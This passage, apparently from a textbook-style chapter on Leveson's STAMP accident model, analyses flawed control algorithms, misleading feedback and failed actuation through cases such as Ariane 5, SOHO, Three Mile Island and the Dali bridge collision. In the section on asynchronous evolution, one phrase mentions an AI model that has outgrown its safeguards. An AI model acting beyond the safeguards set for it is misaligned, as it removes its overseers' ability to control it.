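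The guidance is also weaker on the two items in the 2004 list that concern something missing from the whole structure. Unidentified hazards no longer have an entry, and coordination problems, which include cases where nobody has been given the task, no longer have a heading. Analysts write scenarios about hazards and controllers already in their model, so these are the omissions they are least likely to find by writing more scenarios.

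## Control algorithms that are wrong or have become wrong

A control algorithm may be the logic of a program, such as a stored list of commands for a spacecraft, or the procedures that people follow, including an operator's habit of skipping a check. Leveson notes that people's procedures depend on their initial training, written instructions and what they have since learned on the job.

According to Leveson, an algorithm can fail to enforce a safety constraint because its designers made a mistake, because the process changed while the algorithm stayed the same, or because someone modified it incorrectly. Maintainers change software deliberately, while people tend to change their own procedures gradually and without noticing.

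### Flawed when created

Leveson and Thomas list a wrong specification and an incorrect implementation as separate reasons a newly created algorithm may be unsafe. Testing a program against its specification can reveal an implementation error but not an error in the specification itself.

In one of the handbook's examples, a US Navy pilot on a planned test had to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was in a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody involved in the test knew about the substitution rule. The program did what its designers intended, so checking the code against the design would have found nothing wrong.

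Leveson traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the two decades before the 2011 book to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. One reason is that the expert who decides how an autopilot should behave passes the requirements to a software engineer, who may know too little about autopilots to tell what is missing. In the batch reactor case, nobody told the programmers that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently thought the order did not matter. Leveson uses the software researcher Matthew Jaffe's definition of completeness, under which a specification is complete if it distinguishes the desired program from every undesired program that someone might write. The reactor's specification was incomplete because a program that opened the valves in the dangerous order would also have satisfied it.

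Leveson also cites a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous errors came mostly from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. But the study covered only errors that had survived until integration and system testing, by which time programmers had presumably removed many of their coding mistakes. It is therefore better evidence of which errors persist than of which errors programmers make most often.

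An autobrake that treats its previous command as successful will not send another, a flaw that Leveson and Thomas consider common. The flaw is especially dangerous when no feedback shows whether the command worked, and it is easy to miss in testing because it has no effect as long as the brakes respond.

### Overtaken by a change in the process

A sound algorithm can become unsafe through what Leplat calls *asynchronous evolution*, in which another part of the system changes while the algorithm stays the same. The change may be a careful redesign whose effects elsewhere nobody considered, or a gradual deterioration. Leveson explains that in both cases the danger comes from people or components that still expect the changed part to behave as it used to. That part can be a machine, an organisation, an AI model that has outgrown its safeguards, or even one person. Before the Black Hawk shootdown,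 the control structure lost an important component when someone who had been key to communication between the Army and the Air Force left.

The best-documented example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the main engine's ignition command. Its navigation units used nearly the same software as those of its predecessor, Ariane 4. The software included a function for aligning the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for a while after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, staff could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

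ESA/CNES's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the official inquiry report, traces the failure to the alignment function. This function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large and the conversion failed. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

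The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, the horizontal velocity did have such a margin. ESA/CNES found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. As a result, no test of the unit used that trajectory.

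Leveson treats the accident as asynchronous evolution, because the trajectory changed and the software did not. ESA/CNES instead attribute the accident to "specification and design errors", which sounds more like an algorithm that was flawed from the start. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the software was adequate for Ariane 4 but never for Ariane 5. The classification depends on whether the analyst considers the algorithm to have been created when the engineers wrote it or when they adopted it for the new rocket. The shutdown rule is easier to classify. It makes sense if a random hardware fault affects one unit and the backup can take over, but not if both units share a design error, so it was flawed whatever the trajectory.

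In Leveson's example of implanted pacemakers, the designers had assumed that patients would be adults who would lie quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, who could not be relied on to lie still. The device was the same and still worked as designed, but the hazard analysis no longer covered the actual patients. Leveson does not describe any resulting injury.

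### Wrongly modified

The engineers who kept Ariane 4's software presumably thought it unwise to change something that worked well. The near-loss of the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) in 1998 shows that such changes can be dangerous. SOHO, a spacecraft operated jointly by ESA and NASA, had three gyroscopes for measuring roll. Gyro A was essential to the safe mode, a simple backup mode that keeps the spacecraft pointed at the Sun after a fault. Gyros wear out, so the flight operations team changed some stored command sequences to run the gyros less.

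One of these sequences, A_CONFIG_N, had previously only reconfigured the gyros after calibration. In February 1997 the team added an option to stop gyro A. The usual sequence for stopping the gyros also enabled an onboard function that would restart gyro A if the spacecraft entered safe mode. The joint NASA/ESA investigation (1998) found that the person who modified A_CONFIG_N had left out the command to enable this function because they did not know the system well enough.

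Nobody used the new option until 24 June 1998. That day, an error in a different sequence made gyro B indicate 20 times the true roll rate, which triggered safe mode while gyro A was stopped. The ground team corrected gyro B but did not notice the problem with gyro A. During the recovery, the onboard computer used gyro A, calculated a roll error that did not exist, and fired thrusters to correct it, which made the spacecraft spin. Gyro B correctly indicated the spin but gyro A indicated none, and the ground team concluded that gyro B was faulty and switched it off. They lost contact with the spacecraft about two and a half hours after the computer started using gyro A.

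The emergency lasted over five hours, and checking at any point whether gyro A was spinning would have prevented the loss. Engineers later recovered the spacecraft, and ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) reported that all its instruments were on again by December, though it no longer had a spare roll gyro.

Leveson cites SOHO as another case of asynchronous evolution, saying that nobody told the operators that a procedure had changed. According to NASA/ESA, however, the operations team made the change itself, and the people who did not hear of it were at NASA, ESA and the manufacturer, Matra Marconi Space. The modified procedure, A_CONFIG_N, kept its old name, so anyone who reviewed the day's script, a list of such names, would have seen nothing new. The people who had not heard of the change did have outdated expectations of the procedure. But the modification also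 wrongly left out a command, and telling more people about it would have helped only if one of them had noticed the omission.

### How practice departs from procedure

The SOHO team also departed from its written procedures. Before beginning a recovery, the script required operators to confirm that gyro A was spinning and to examine data saved just before the fault, but they did neither. The designers had provided for at least 48 hours in safe mode so that staff could work out what was wrong, but the team began the recovery almost immediately. A similar shortcut in March 1998 had triggered a second safe mode without doing lasting damage, and NASA/ESA concluded that this had given the team false confidence.

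Leveson considers it normal for operators to depart from written procedures. Designers write procedures for an idealised plant in which a valve closes in the average time, but real valves vary and age. Updates to the procedures always lag behind changes in the plant. Operators learn how the plant behaves now by experimenting, and they sometimes find a safe limit only by crossing it. They are also under pressure to save time. Studies of nuclear power plants have repeatedly found that operators modify their instructions in ways that seem rational given their workload. Following every rule exactly can slow work so much that employees use "working to rule" as an alternative to a strike.

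If nearly everyone departs from the written procedure, an investigator can nearly always find a violation after an accident. Leveson is therefore not surprised that investigations blame operator error for 70–80% of accidents, and does not think this explains much. The same improvisation counts as good work when it succeeds. Leveson also follows the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in arguing that procedures tend to drift towards the limits of safety, rather than change at random, because people look for cheaper and faster ways to work. Managers and regulators influence the pressure to save money and time and can monitor the drift, so STAMP treats it as a flaw in the control structure.

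The details of the SOHO investigation support this view better than its headline finding does. NASA/ESA describe the loss as a direct result of operational errors, but they also found that the team was working through an unusually demanding plan with no extra staff and no time set aside for problems. NASA had reduced the job of overseeing operations to less than a tenth of one person's time. A 1994 report had noted that the control room could not conveniently display the data saved before a fault, and nobody had resolved the problem. A different team in the same position might well have taken the same shortcuts.

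Operators should not always be free to improvise, and Leveson criticises the idea that safety comes from letting front-line staff use their own judgement. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, which works because the aircraft can almost always circle safely and try again. At busy airports, however, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Their decision was sensible for their own aircraft, but they lacked the information to judge its wider effects.

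### Recording assumptions and checking them

A control algorithm can become unsafe when its assumptions stop being true, so Leveson requires engineers to record those assumptions in a form that others can retrieve. The handbook illustrates this with TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions and tells them how to avoid one. Its designers required it to handle aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots because they assumed that no commercial aircraft flies faster than 600 knots. They also assumed that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for 20 years. With these figures recorded, anyone planning faster aircraft or denser traffic can see which parts of TCAS to re-examine.

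Information may be harder to retrieve than to record. An engineer from SOHO's manufacturer had told the operations team by e-mail that it must re-enable the restart function every time it stopped gyro A. The message concerned other sequences, and its content was never incorporated into A_CONFIG_N. On Ariane 5, the partners had agreed which variables to leave unprotected, but ESA/CNES found no justification in the source code, and the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers. ESA/CNES recommended giving justification documents the same attention as code.

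Change management is meant to ensure that people look up the assumptions before they change anything. NASA/ESA recommended reviewing the whole process for changing SOHO's procedures, including who may propose and approve changes, how they validate them, and how users learn about them. But approval alone is a weak safeguard. Partners at several contractual levels had approved the decision about Ariane 5's variables. Another approval probably would not have exposed the error, but a test with the new trajectory would have.

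Some assumptions fail without anyone proposing a change, as with the pacemakers, so organisations also need feedback on whether they still hold. The handbook recommends writing down how and when to check each important assumption, and what to do if it proves false. Leveson and Thomas want the response decided in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings. Some checks are needed only after a particular event, such as a reduction in the permitted distance between aircraft.

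The same method can detect when practice drifts. TCAS lets pilots turn off its instructions for avoiding a collision, on the assumption that they will do so only during take-off or when approaching parallel runways. Airlines that already collect flight data could check whether pilots use the setting at other times. Leveson wrote the TCAS specification, including its assumptions, alone and in spare time over a few months, which suggests that the work is manageable. But Leveson had already worked on the system's certification, so a newcomer would probably need longer. The method also cannot monitor assumptions that nobody has noticed, and "the patient is an adult" may seem too obvious to write down.

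### Algorithm or process model?

One way to tell a flawed algorithm from a flawed process model is to ask whether the same algorithm would have chosen a safe action had the controller known the true state of the process. If it would have, the flaw was in the process model; otherwise, it was in the algorithm. When SOHO's team switched off gyro B, the process model was at fault, because they would presumably have left gyro B on had they known that gyro A was stopped. The missing command in A_CONFIG_N was a flaw in the algorithm, because the sequence would have omitted it regardless of what anyone knew.

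The test does not clearly classify the flaw in the autobrake that sends one brake command and never repeats it. Leveson and Thomas call this a flaw in the algorithm, but two programs that behave identically on the runway can be classified differently. Suppose the program has a variable for whether the aircraft is braking, sets it to "yes" when it sends the command, and sends another command whenever the variable is "no". With the correct value, it would have sent the command again, so the flaw is in its process model. If the program has no such variable and moves on to its next step after sending the command, there is no wrong value to correct, so the flaw is in the algorithm.

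Even reading the code may not show whether a flaw lies in the control algorithm or the process model. In the first program, a bad rule makes the value false, and Leveson describes wrong updating of a process model as an error in the controller's algorithm. Leveson and Thomas also classify bad tuning as a process model flaw, because the numbers that set how strongly a controller reacts represent beliefs about how the process will respond. By that reasoning, almost any number in an algorithm could count as a belief.

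The label makes little difference to an engineer repairing the autobrake, because either program needs a signal that shows whether the aircraft is slowing down and a rule for repeating the command if it is not.

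## Missing, late or false feedback and mistaken process models

A signal that shows whether the aircraft is slowing down fixes the autobrake only if the signal is correct. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory, that no control system performs better than its measuring channel, which carries information about the process to the controller. If a thermostat has a target of 20 °C and a sensor that reads 2 °C too high, even a perfect control algorithm will hold the reading at 20 °C and the room at 18 °C. More generally, if the sensor reports y = x + b, where x is the true temperature and b is the sensor's error, a controller that drives y to the target r leaves the room at x = r − b.

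Taken literally, the principle is too strong. Random errors partly cancel, so a controller that combines many readings with a good process model can estimate the temperature more accurately than any single reading. Some safeguards need no measurement, such as the old railway signals Leveson mentions, in which a weight pulled the arm to "stop" if the control cable broke. The principle does hold for active control if "measuring channel" means everything the controller can find out, but it sets only an upper limit on performance, because operators who have the right information can still do badly.

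Information travels from the process to a sensor, along a channel to the controller, and into the process model. Leveson and Thomas have analysts start from a mistaken belief and trace this path backwards. The flaws they list fall into four groups.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Design of the loop | Nobody provided for the feedback |
| Process to sensor | The sensor misses a change, measures it wrongly, or measures something else |
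| Sensor to controller | The channel loses, alters or delays readings, or delivers them out of order |
| Controller to process model | The controller ignores a reading or misreads it |

### Feedback that nobody provided

Operators used to stand next to their machines and work them through mechanical linkages, so they could hear and feel what the process was doing. A flickering gauge needle in a train's cab showed that the engine valves were responding to slight changes in pressure, and that the gauge was connected and its pointer free to move. Electromechanical controls let operators work from further away, so designers had to decide in advance what operators would need to know. Leveson points out that a designer who did not foresee a situation may not have foreseen the need for information about it either.

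Designers can easily overlook information that a system provides without anyone having designed it. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. Leveson and Thomas explain that an aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, and the simulator's software did not reproduce the dip. Without it, pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Adding the dip to the software would solve the problem, which stronger pedals would only have hidden.

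The crash near Cali in 1995, in which a pilot typed R and the aircraft turned towards mountains, also involved missing feedback. According to Leveson, the accident report cites as a contributing factor that the cockpit displays left out waypoints (coordinates that mark points in space) behind the aircraft. The crew did not realise that it had already passed the waypoint it was searching for. Nothing on the display distinguished a waypoint behind the aircraft from one that was missing for some other reason, so the crew would have been misled even if every waypoint shown was in the right place. The flight management computer also did not indicate that the first beacon it listed under R was not the closest one with that label. Either piece of information might have prompted the crew to check its position.

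Leaving passed waypoints off a display is presumably sensible on most flights, since pilots mainly need to see what lies ahead. This makes missing feedback hard to find by testing, because tests of an accurate display will reveal an omission only if somebody has thought of the unusual situation in which it matters.

### Accurate sensors that mislead

A sensor may break, lose power, drift, or reach the end of its scale. Engineers can find most such faults by testing the sensor itself. It is harder to guard against a sensor that works perfectly and still misleads the controller, and Leveson and Thomas give the example of zero wheel speed when the wheels are locked but the aircraft is moving. The sensor measures how fast the wheel turns. Multiplying this by the tyre's circumference gives the aircraft's speed, provided that the tyre rolls without slipping. A locked wheel slides, so the calculation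 gives zero at any speed. (The autobrake that registers a stop during anti-skid braking makes a brief version of the same mistake.)

A second wheel-speed sensor would not help, because it would also correctly read zero. The controller needs a measurement that does not depend on the tyres gripping the runway, such as the aircraft's deceleration.

An accident in Moscow in 2012 shows how one misleading measurement can produce two mistaken models. A Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft, are dangerous in flight, so the system would not deploy them without evidence of a landing. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual, and with little runway left they quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft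 forwards instead, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. Two assumptions that are correct on nearly every landing were wrong on this one. The system treated the aircraft as airborne because the switches detected no weight on the wheels, and the pilots believed the reversers were out because they had commanded them to deploy.

### Readings lost, altered or delayed on the way

In June 1980, the US military's command headquarters received warnings that a major nuclear attack was under way, and forces prepared to retaliate. Officers contacted the warning sensors directly, learned that they had detected no missiles, and cancelled the alert. The same thing happened three days later. Leveson traces the warnings to routine messages that the system sent continuously to test its communication circuits. These messages had the format of a real report and listed 000 land-based and 000 submarine-launched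 missiles. A computer chip failed and replaced some zeros with twos. Engineers later changed the messages so that they reported only on the circuits.

The officers could correct the computer because they could reach the sensors without going through it. Leveson concludes that people cannot supervise automation if all their information comes from it, and warns that designers have been removing such direct routes because they believe computer displays are enough. However, an independent channel needs its own equipment and upkeep, and operators will rarely use it.

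An accident may also destroy a feedback channel when the controller needs it. When an engine came off the wing of a DC-10, it severed control cables and hydraulic lines. The damage disabled several warnings, including a stall warning light, and the crew did not know that the slats on the front edge of the wing had retracted. Leveson thinks the crew might have saved the aircraft with this information.

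People find it hard to notice that a signal has stopped. One nuclear power plant replaced the analogue unit that displayed its alarms with a digital one, and skipped the safety analysis because the two were considered equivalent. The old unit's screens went blank when it failed, but the new unit's screens froze, so the operators kept looking at a plausible but outdated picture of the plant. In a launch control system that NASA was designing, an operator could temporarily switch off the alarms without the display showing it. An operator arriving for the next shift would have had no way to tell disabled alarms from a system with nothing wrong. Computers can detect a missing signal better than people, because a programmer can set a timer that reports when an expected message has not arrived.

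Readings that arrive in the wrong order can be as confusing as missing ones. Large plants measure some variables every few seconds and others every few minutes. Suppose a plant measures pressure every three seconds and a valve's position every two minutes. If the valve opens and the pressure falls, the display may show the fall nearly two minutes before it shows the open valve, and an operator might reasonably spend that time looking for a leak elsewhere. If the valve closes again before its next reading, there may be no record that it opened.

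### Readings ignored or misread

Correct information can reach a controller and have no effect. Leveson and Thomas list several reasons, including that the controller may be switched off or busy with another task, or its process model may have no way to represent the information. For example, a program with no variable for whether the brakes responded cannot record that they failed to respond, even if its sensors detect the failure.

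A common reason human operators disregard real warnings is that they receive too many alarms. To warn operators early enough for a gentle correction, designers have to set the alarm limits close to normal conditions, where harmless variations will sometimes trigger an alarm. After enough false alarms, operators stop believing the real ones. Setting the limits further from normal conditions reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond, so adjusting the limits can't remove both problems.

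More feedback can make a process model worse. A US government report, based on thousands of near accidents that flight crews and ground staff reported voluntarily, recommended disabling the sound that warns crews about their altitude, except on a few long-distance flights. Crews had come to wait for the sound instead of watching their altitude, and flew past their assigned level more often. They rarely overshot it in bad weather, when they were paying most attention.

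The design of a message can also encourage people to ignore or misread it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed several patients. It displayed the same message whether a dose was too low or too high, and Leveson notes that operators could continue a treatment five times after an error message by pressing a key. The display did not distinguish dangerous errors from trivial ones, so an operator who had seen many trivial ones had little reason to stop.

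### The light at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that an indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators relied on the light and believed the valve had closed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reported that the staff did not know cooling water was pouring out. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators shut a backup valve behind it. By then the top of the reactor core was above the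 water, and the fuel was overheating.

According to the official account of the accident, the valve opened automatically and correctly, and the false indication concerned its closing. Leveson's 2004 paper instead says that the operators commanded the valve to open and received feedback that it had opened when it had not, and the 2011 book repeats this. That description fits a different accident in the book, an explosion in a US Air Force system. An operator sent a command to open a relief valve, two lights on the control board came on, and the operator therefore left a secondary valve shut. The lights showed only that a signal had reached the primary valve, which had not opened. Engineers had carried out an extensive quantitative safety analysis, which included the chance that both valves would fail but not the chance that somebody had wired the lights to the wrong thing.

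The relief valve at Three Mile Island had also stuck open a year before the accident, and according to the President's Commission, the light was installed after that. So the plant's management had recognised that feedback about the valve was missing, but the light they added gave feedback about the command instead.

Operators had other evidence that the valve was open. Under one of their procedures, a temperature of 200 °F (93 °C) in the drain pipe below the valve indicated an open valve, and instruments recorded up to 285 °F (141 °C). But the pipe was usually hot, because one of the valves leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered normal readings close to 200 °F and attributed the higher ones to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The false reading from the light made this explanation more plausible, because it would have been reasonable if the valve had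 closed.

The control room made such clues hard to compare. The President's Commission found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales.

The light was only part of the problem, because the operators also had a mistaken model of how much water the reactor contained. They relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level rose, at first because the coolant was expanding and pumps were adding water, and later because steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water into the tank. The operators were trained to keep the system from filling completely, since that would make its pressure hard to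 control, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The indicator correctly showed the level in the tank, but that level was a misleading measure of the water in the reactor, just as a locked wheel's speed is a misleading measure of a vehicle's speed.

According to the President's Commission, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency water on, even with the valve stuck open. They would also have prevented the damage if they had realised the valve was open and promptly shut the backup valve. A correct belief about either the valve or the water could therefore have kept the accident minor.

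The operators may not have corrected their model of the valve when they finally shut the one behind it. One of them testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and that the crew tried this because they could think of nothing else. They did not restore the full emergency water supply until almost an hour later.

Feedback had also failed at a higher level of the control structure. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The water level in the pressurizer rose there too, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water supply. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the crew shut the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated, and a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal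 memorandum that the same events at full power could well have uncovered the core. But the President's Commission found that nobody told the companies running similar plants what their operators should do. Information from the incident reached people who could have acted on it, but the operators' training did not change.

### Measure the effect, not the order

Leveson's rule for designers is that feedback about a command should show whether the valve actually opened, and not merely that the command reached it. The advantage can be large. Suppose a valve sticks with probability p when it receives a command to close. A light wired to the command behaves the same way whether or not the valve sticks, so an operator who sees it should still put the probability of a stuck valve at p. Now suppose the light is wired to a position sensor that wrongly shows "closed" for a fraction f of stuck valves,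 and is always right about valves that have closed. After a "closed" reading, the probability that the valve is stuck is

pf / (pf + 1 − p).

If, for illustration, the valve sticks once in 50 times and the sensor misses one stuck valve in 100, the chance that the valve is stuck when the light indicates it moved is about 1 in 4,900. With the light wired to the command instead of the sensor, the chance is 1 in 50.

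A command indicator is still tempting to install because it needs no sensor on a hot, pressurised pipe and matches the valve's position whenever the valve works. Operators may therefore see it be right hundreds of times and come to treat it as a measurement. It also helps locate faults. If one light shows that the close command arrived and another shows that the valve is still open, the problem is in the valve, not the wiring. For this use, the indicator's label should read "close signal sent", not "closed".

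The effect of a command can be measured at several points. After Three Mile Island, the NRC called for all licensed plants and all applicants for an operating licence to have control room indicators for the position of their relief and safety valves. Acoustic sensors can also detect steam rushing through a valve, because it is much louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut. The Electric Power Research Institute sponsored an evaluation of these sensors. They respond to the flow, which is closer to what the operators needed to know than the position of the valve's moving parts.

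Neither device would have corrected the operators' belief about the water in the reactor. US regulations deal with that separately. A list in the NRC's *References and Guidance* includes one requirement for direct indication of valve position and another for instruments that detect inadequate core cooling. The most useful measurement is usually of the variable in the safety constraint. In the English batch reactor, the constraint was that water must be flowing, so a flow meter would be better than a position sensor on the water valve, which could be wide open with nothing in the pipe.

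The drawback of measuring effects is that they take time to appear. If a computer opens the water valve and immediately detects no flow, that is little evidence of a fault. The computer needs a rule for how long to wait before treating the lack of flow as a fault, and for what to do then. Leveson also wants controllers to have a response for feedback that comes too early, since flow that begins before the command must have some other cause.

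### Four routes to a mistaken process model

Leveson describes four ways a process model can differ from the process. The model may be wrong from the start, it may lack the feedback needed to keep it correct, the controller may update it incorrectly, or delays may leave it temporarily out of date.

The pilots at Cali had a mistaken process model from the start. They expected R to mean the Rozo beacon in the navigation database, as it did on their approach chart. No instrument had malfunctioned and nothing had changed during the flight, so the belief should have been corrected before take-off.

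A model that starts out correct may stop receiving updates, often when a computer restarts. Leveson discusses a design for a mobile robot that services the heat-resistant tiles on a spacecraft. Its stabiliser legs must be out before its arm extends, or it may fall over. If the computer shuts down with the legs out and somebody retracts them before it restarts, the computer may still have "legs extended" in memory and move the arm. The recommended protection is to set every such variable to "unknown" at each start and leave it there until a new reading arrives. The programmers must then specify what the robot may do while the value is unknown and how long it should wait for a reading.

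In other cases the controller receives the reading but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Ariane 5's main computer treated diagnostic data as flight data, and the operators at Three Mile Island misinterpreted the rising water level. Adding another sensor of the same kind would not correct this error, so engineers have to change how the controller interprets the data it already receives.

Delayed feedback makes a controller's process model wrong only temporarily, but that can be long enough to cause an accident. At the highest closing speed that TCAS had to handle, the distance between two aircraft shrinks by a third of a nautical mile, or about 600 metres, every second, so the system has to estimate where the aircraft are now from measurements of where they were. Sometimes a controller can choose between a quick measurement and an accurate one. A water utility can measure residual chlorine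 for an early hint of contamination, or it can test samples for bacteria, which is more reliable but takes longer. Leveson considers both useful, and a utility that relied only on the bacterial test would be acting on old information. Delays in carrying out commands add to the delays in feedback.

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas gives a different set of four reasons: the controller receives incorrect information, misinterprets or ignores correct information, does not receive information in time, or needs information that does not exist. All of these concern what reaches the controller during operation, and the list has no separate entry for a model that was wrong from the start. Such a model could arguably be classed under missing information, since it survives only because no feedback contradicts it. At the Moerdijk plant, for example, a new test would have shown that the catalyst was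 no longer inert. But an analyst using the list is likely to think first of sensors and signals, and may not ask what the operators believed before they arrived at work.

### How often mistaken models cause accidents

Leveson wrote in 2004 that accidents "most often" result from a mismatch between a controller's process model and the actual state of the process, particularly when they arise from interactions between components and not from a broken part. The 2011 book repeats the claim almost word for word. Neither gives a count or cites a study that does. The support consists of examples, such as software that raised an aircraft's landing gear because it did not register that the aircraft was on the ground, and a captain who ordered the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to sail, believing its doors were closed. The 2004 paper describes STAMP's testing up to then as informal and names three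 accidents to which Leveson and colleagues had applied it.

The claim therefore rests on case experience. That experience is extensive and the examples are real, but they are the cases a supporter of the theory would remember and choose. Establishing "most often" would require selecting a set of accidents before looking at their causes, then counting how many involved a mistaken model.

Counting would also require a stricter definition of an incorrect process model. Elsewhere in the book, Leveson makes the weaker claim that interaction accidents "can usually be explained" in terms of incorrect process models. This is probably true, but partly because analysts can describe almost any unsafe command as the result of a false belief, as they can with the batch reactor's computer. If they always do so, they will find incorrect models in nearly every accident they examine.

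Even a careful count of accidents would leave out the shifts when nothing went wrong. Leveson accepts that no process model is complete, so operators and computers must work with slightly wrong ones all the time, usually without harm. Finding a mistaken model in 90% of accidents would mean little if 90% of ordinary shifts had one too. It would be more useful to compare mistakes about variables that matter to a safety constraint, such as the position of a relief valve, with mistakes about everything else. Without such figures, the claim is a good reason for an investigator to ask early what each controller believed, but a weak basis for deciding how much of a safety budget should go to displays and sensors instead of, say, better control algorithms.

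## Correct commands that are not carried out

A controller can have an accurate process model, choose the right command, and still lose control of the process. Better displays and algorithms do little to prevent such accidents, because the decision was already right. Engineers have to find out where the command stopped between the controller and the process.

### From command to effect

A command may travel to the actuator along a single wire or through a network of switches, routers and satellites, any of which can lose or garble it. Leveson and Thomas also include commands that arrive in the wrong order. If a controller sends "open" and then "close", but the valve receives them in reverse, the valve ends up open even though both commands were correct and arrived. A command can also take effect when it is no longer appropriate, as when the bomb bay door closed on a maintenance worker hours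 after people in the cockpit had ordered it to.

The actuator then has to respond fully and in time. It may not do so because it has failed, worn out or lost power, or because it is carrying out a different controller's command. A weak response is often harder to notice than none, since a valve that opens halfway still allows some flow.

Even if the actuator works, the process may lack something it needs, such as electricity or hydraulic pressure. This is especially dangerous when the emergency itself cuts off that input. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft that used lithium-ion batteries. Its environmental control system was supposed to open valves and remove the smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When one did in 2013, the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move and the system could not clear the smoke effectively. Testing the valves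 on an aircraft with working power would not have revealed the problem.

An outside disturbance can also prevent a correct command from having its intended effect, as when a bird enters an engine and reduces thrust below what the pilot ordered. Disturbances are hard to classify because coping with them is part of a controller's job. One test is whether any available command would have kept the process safe. If a reactor overheats on a hot day with its cooling valve half open, the controller should have opened the valve further, but if the valve was already fully open, no better command was available.

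Finally, a component may act without any command, as when a faulty hydraulic valve applies an aircraft's brakes during take-off. This case belongs here because the controller correctly gave no command, but the process acted anyway.

### The *Dali*

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) describes an accident in Baltimore on 26 March 2024 in which several of these flaws occurred within four minutes. The 984-foot (300-metre) *Dali* was leaving port, with its bow about 3,200 feet from the bridge, when a loose signal wire caused a breaker to open and cut off the ship's low-voltage power. The steering pumps stopped at once, and the main engine shut down eight seconds later. The crew restored low-voltage power after 58 seconds, lost it again about a minute later, and restored it a second time, but the engine stayed off.

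| Time to impact (min:s) | Order or action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3:22 | Helmsman reports the wheel hard over to port | None of the steering pumps had power, so the rudder did not move |
| 2:57 | Pilot orders rudder 20° to port | The rudder moved, but the ship had no propulsion |
| 2:07 | Pilot orders port anchor dropped | A crew member could not release the brake at first, and the chain ran out about 10 seconds before impact |
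| 1:46 | Pilot orders rudder hard to port | The rudder took about half a minute to get there, and had less effect without propulsion |
| 1:23 | Pilot orders bow thruster full to port | The thruster was off because its auxiliary pumps had shut down |

The ship hit a pier, much of the bridge collapsed, and six highway workers died. The NTSB concluded that the pilots and the ship's bridge team acted in time, but that the loss of propulsion so close to the bridge made their actions ineffective.

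Some of the failed orders made no difference to the outcome. The bow thruster was not effective above 5 knots, and the ship was doing 7.5. The NTSB thought the anchor probably could not have slowed or turned the ship enough even if the crew had released it immediately. A simple list of the equipment that didn't respond would give the thruster as much weight as the engine, although only the engine could have made the rudder fully effective.

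### People and organisations as actuators

An actuator may also be a person. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, issues resolution advisories, which instruct pilots to climb, descend or otherwise adjust their vertical speed. Leveson calls the pilot the system's primary actuator and says the pilot "may or may not respond".

Pilots often don't respond correctly to TCAS advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, though pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly, so some of the poor compliance was due to late responses. Delay matters because, at the highest closing speed TCAS had to handle, two aircraft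 get four nautical miles closer in 12 seconds.

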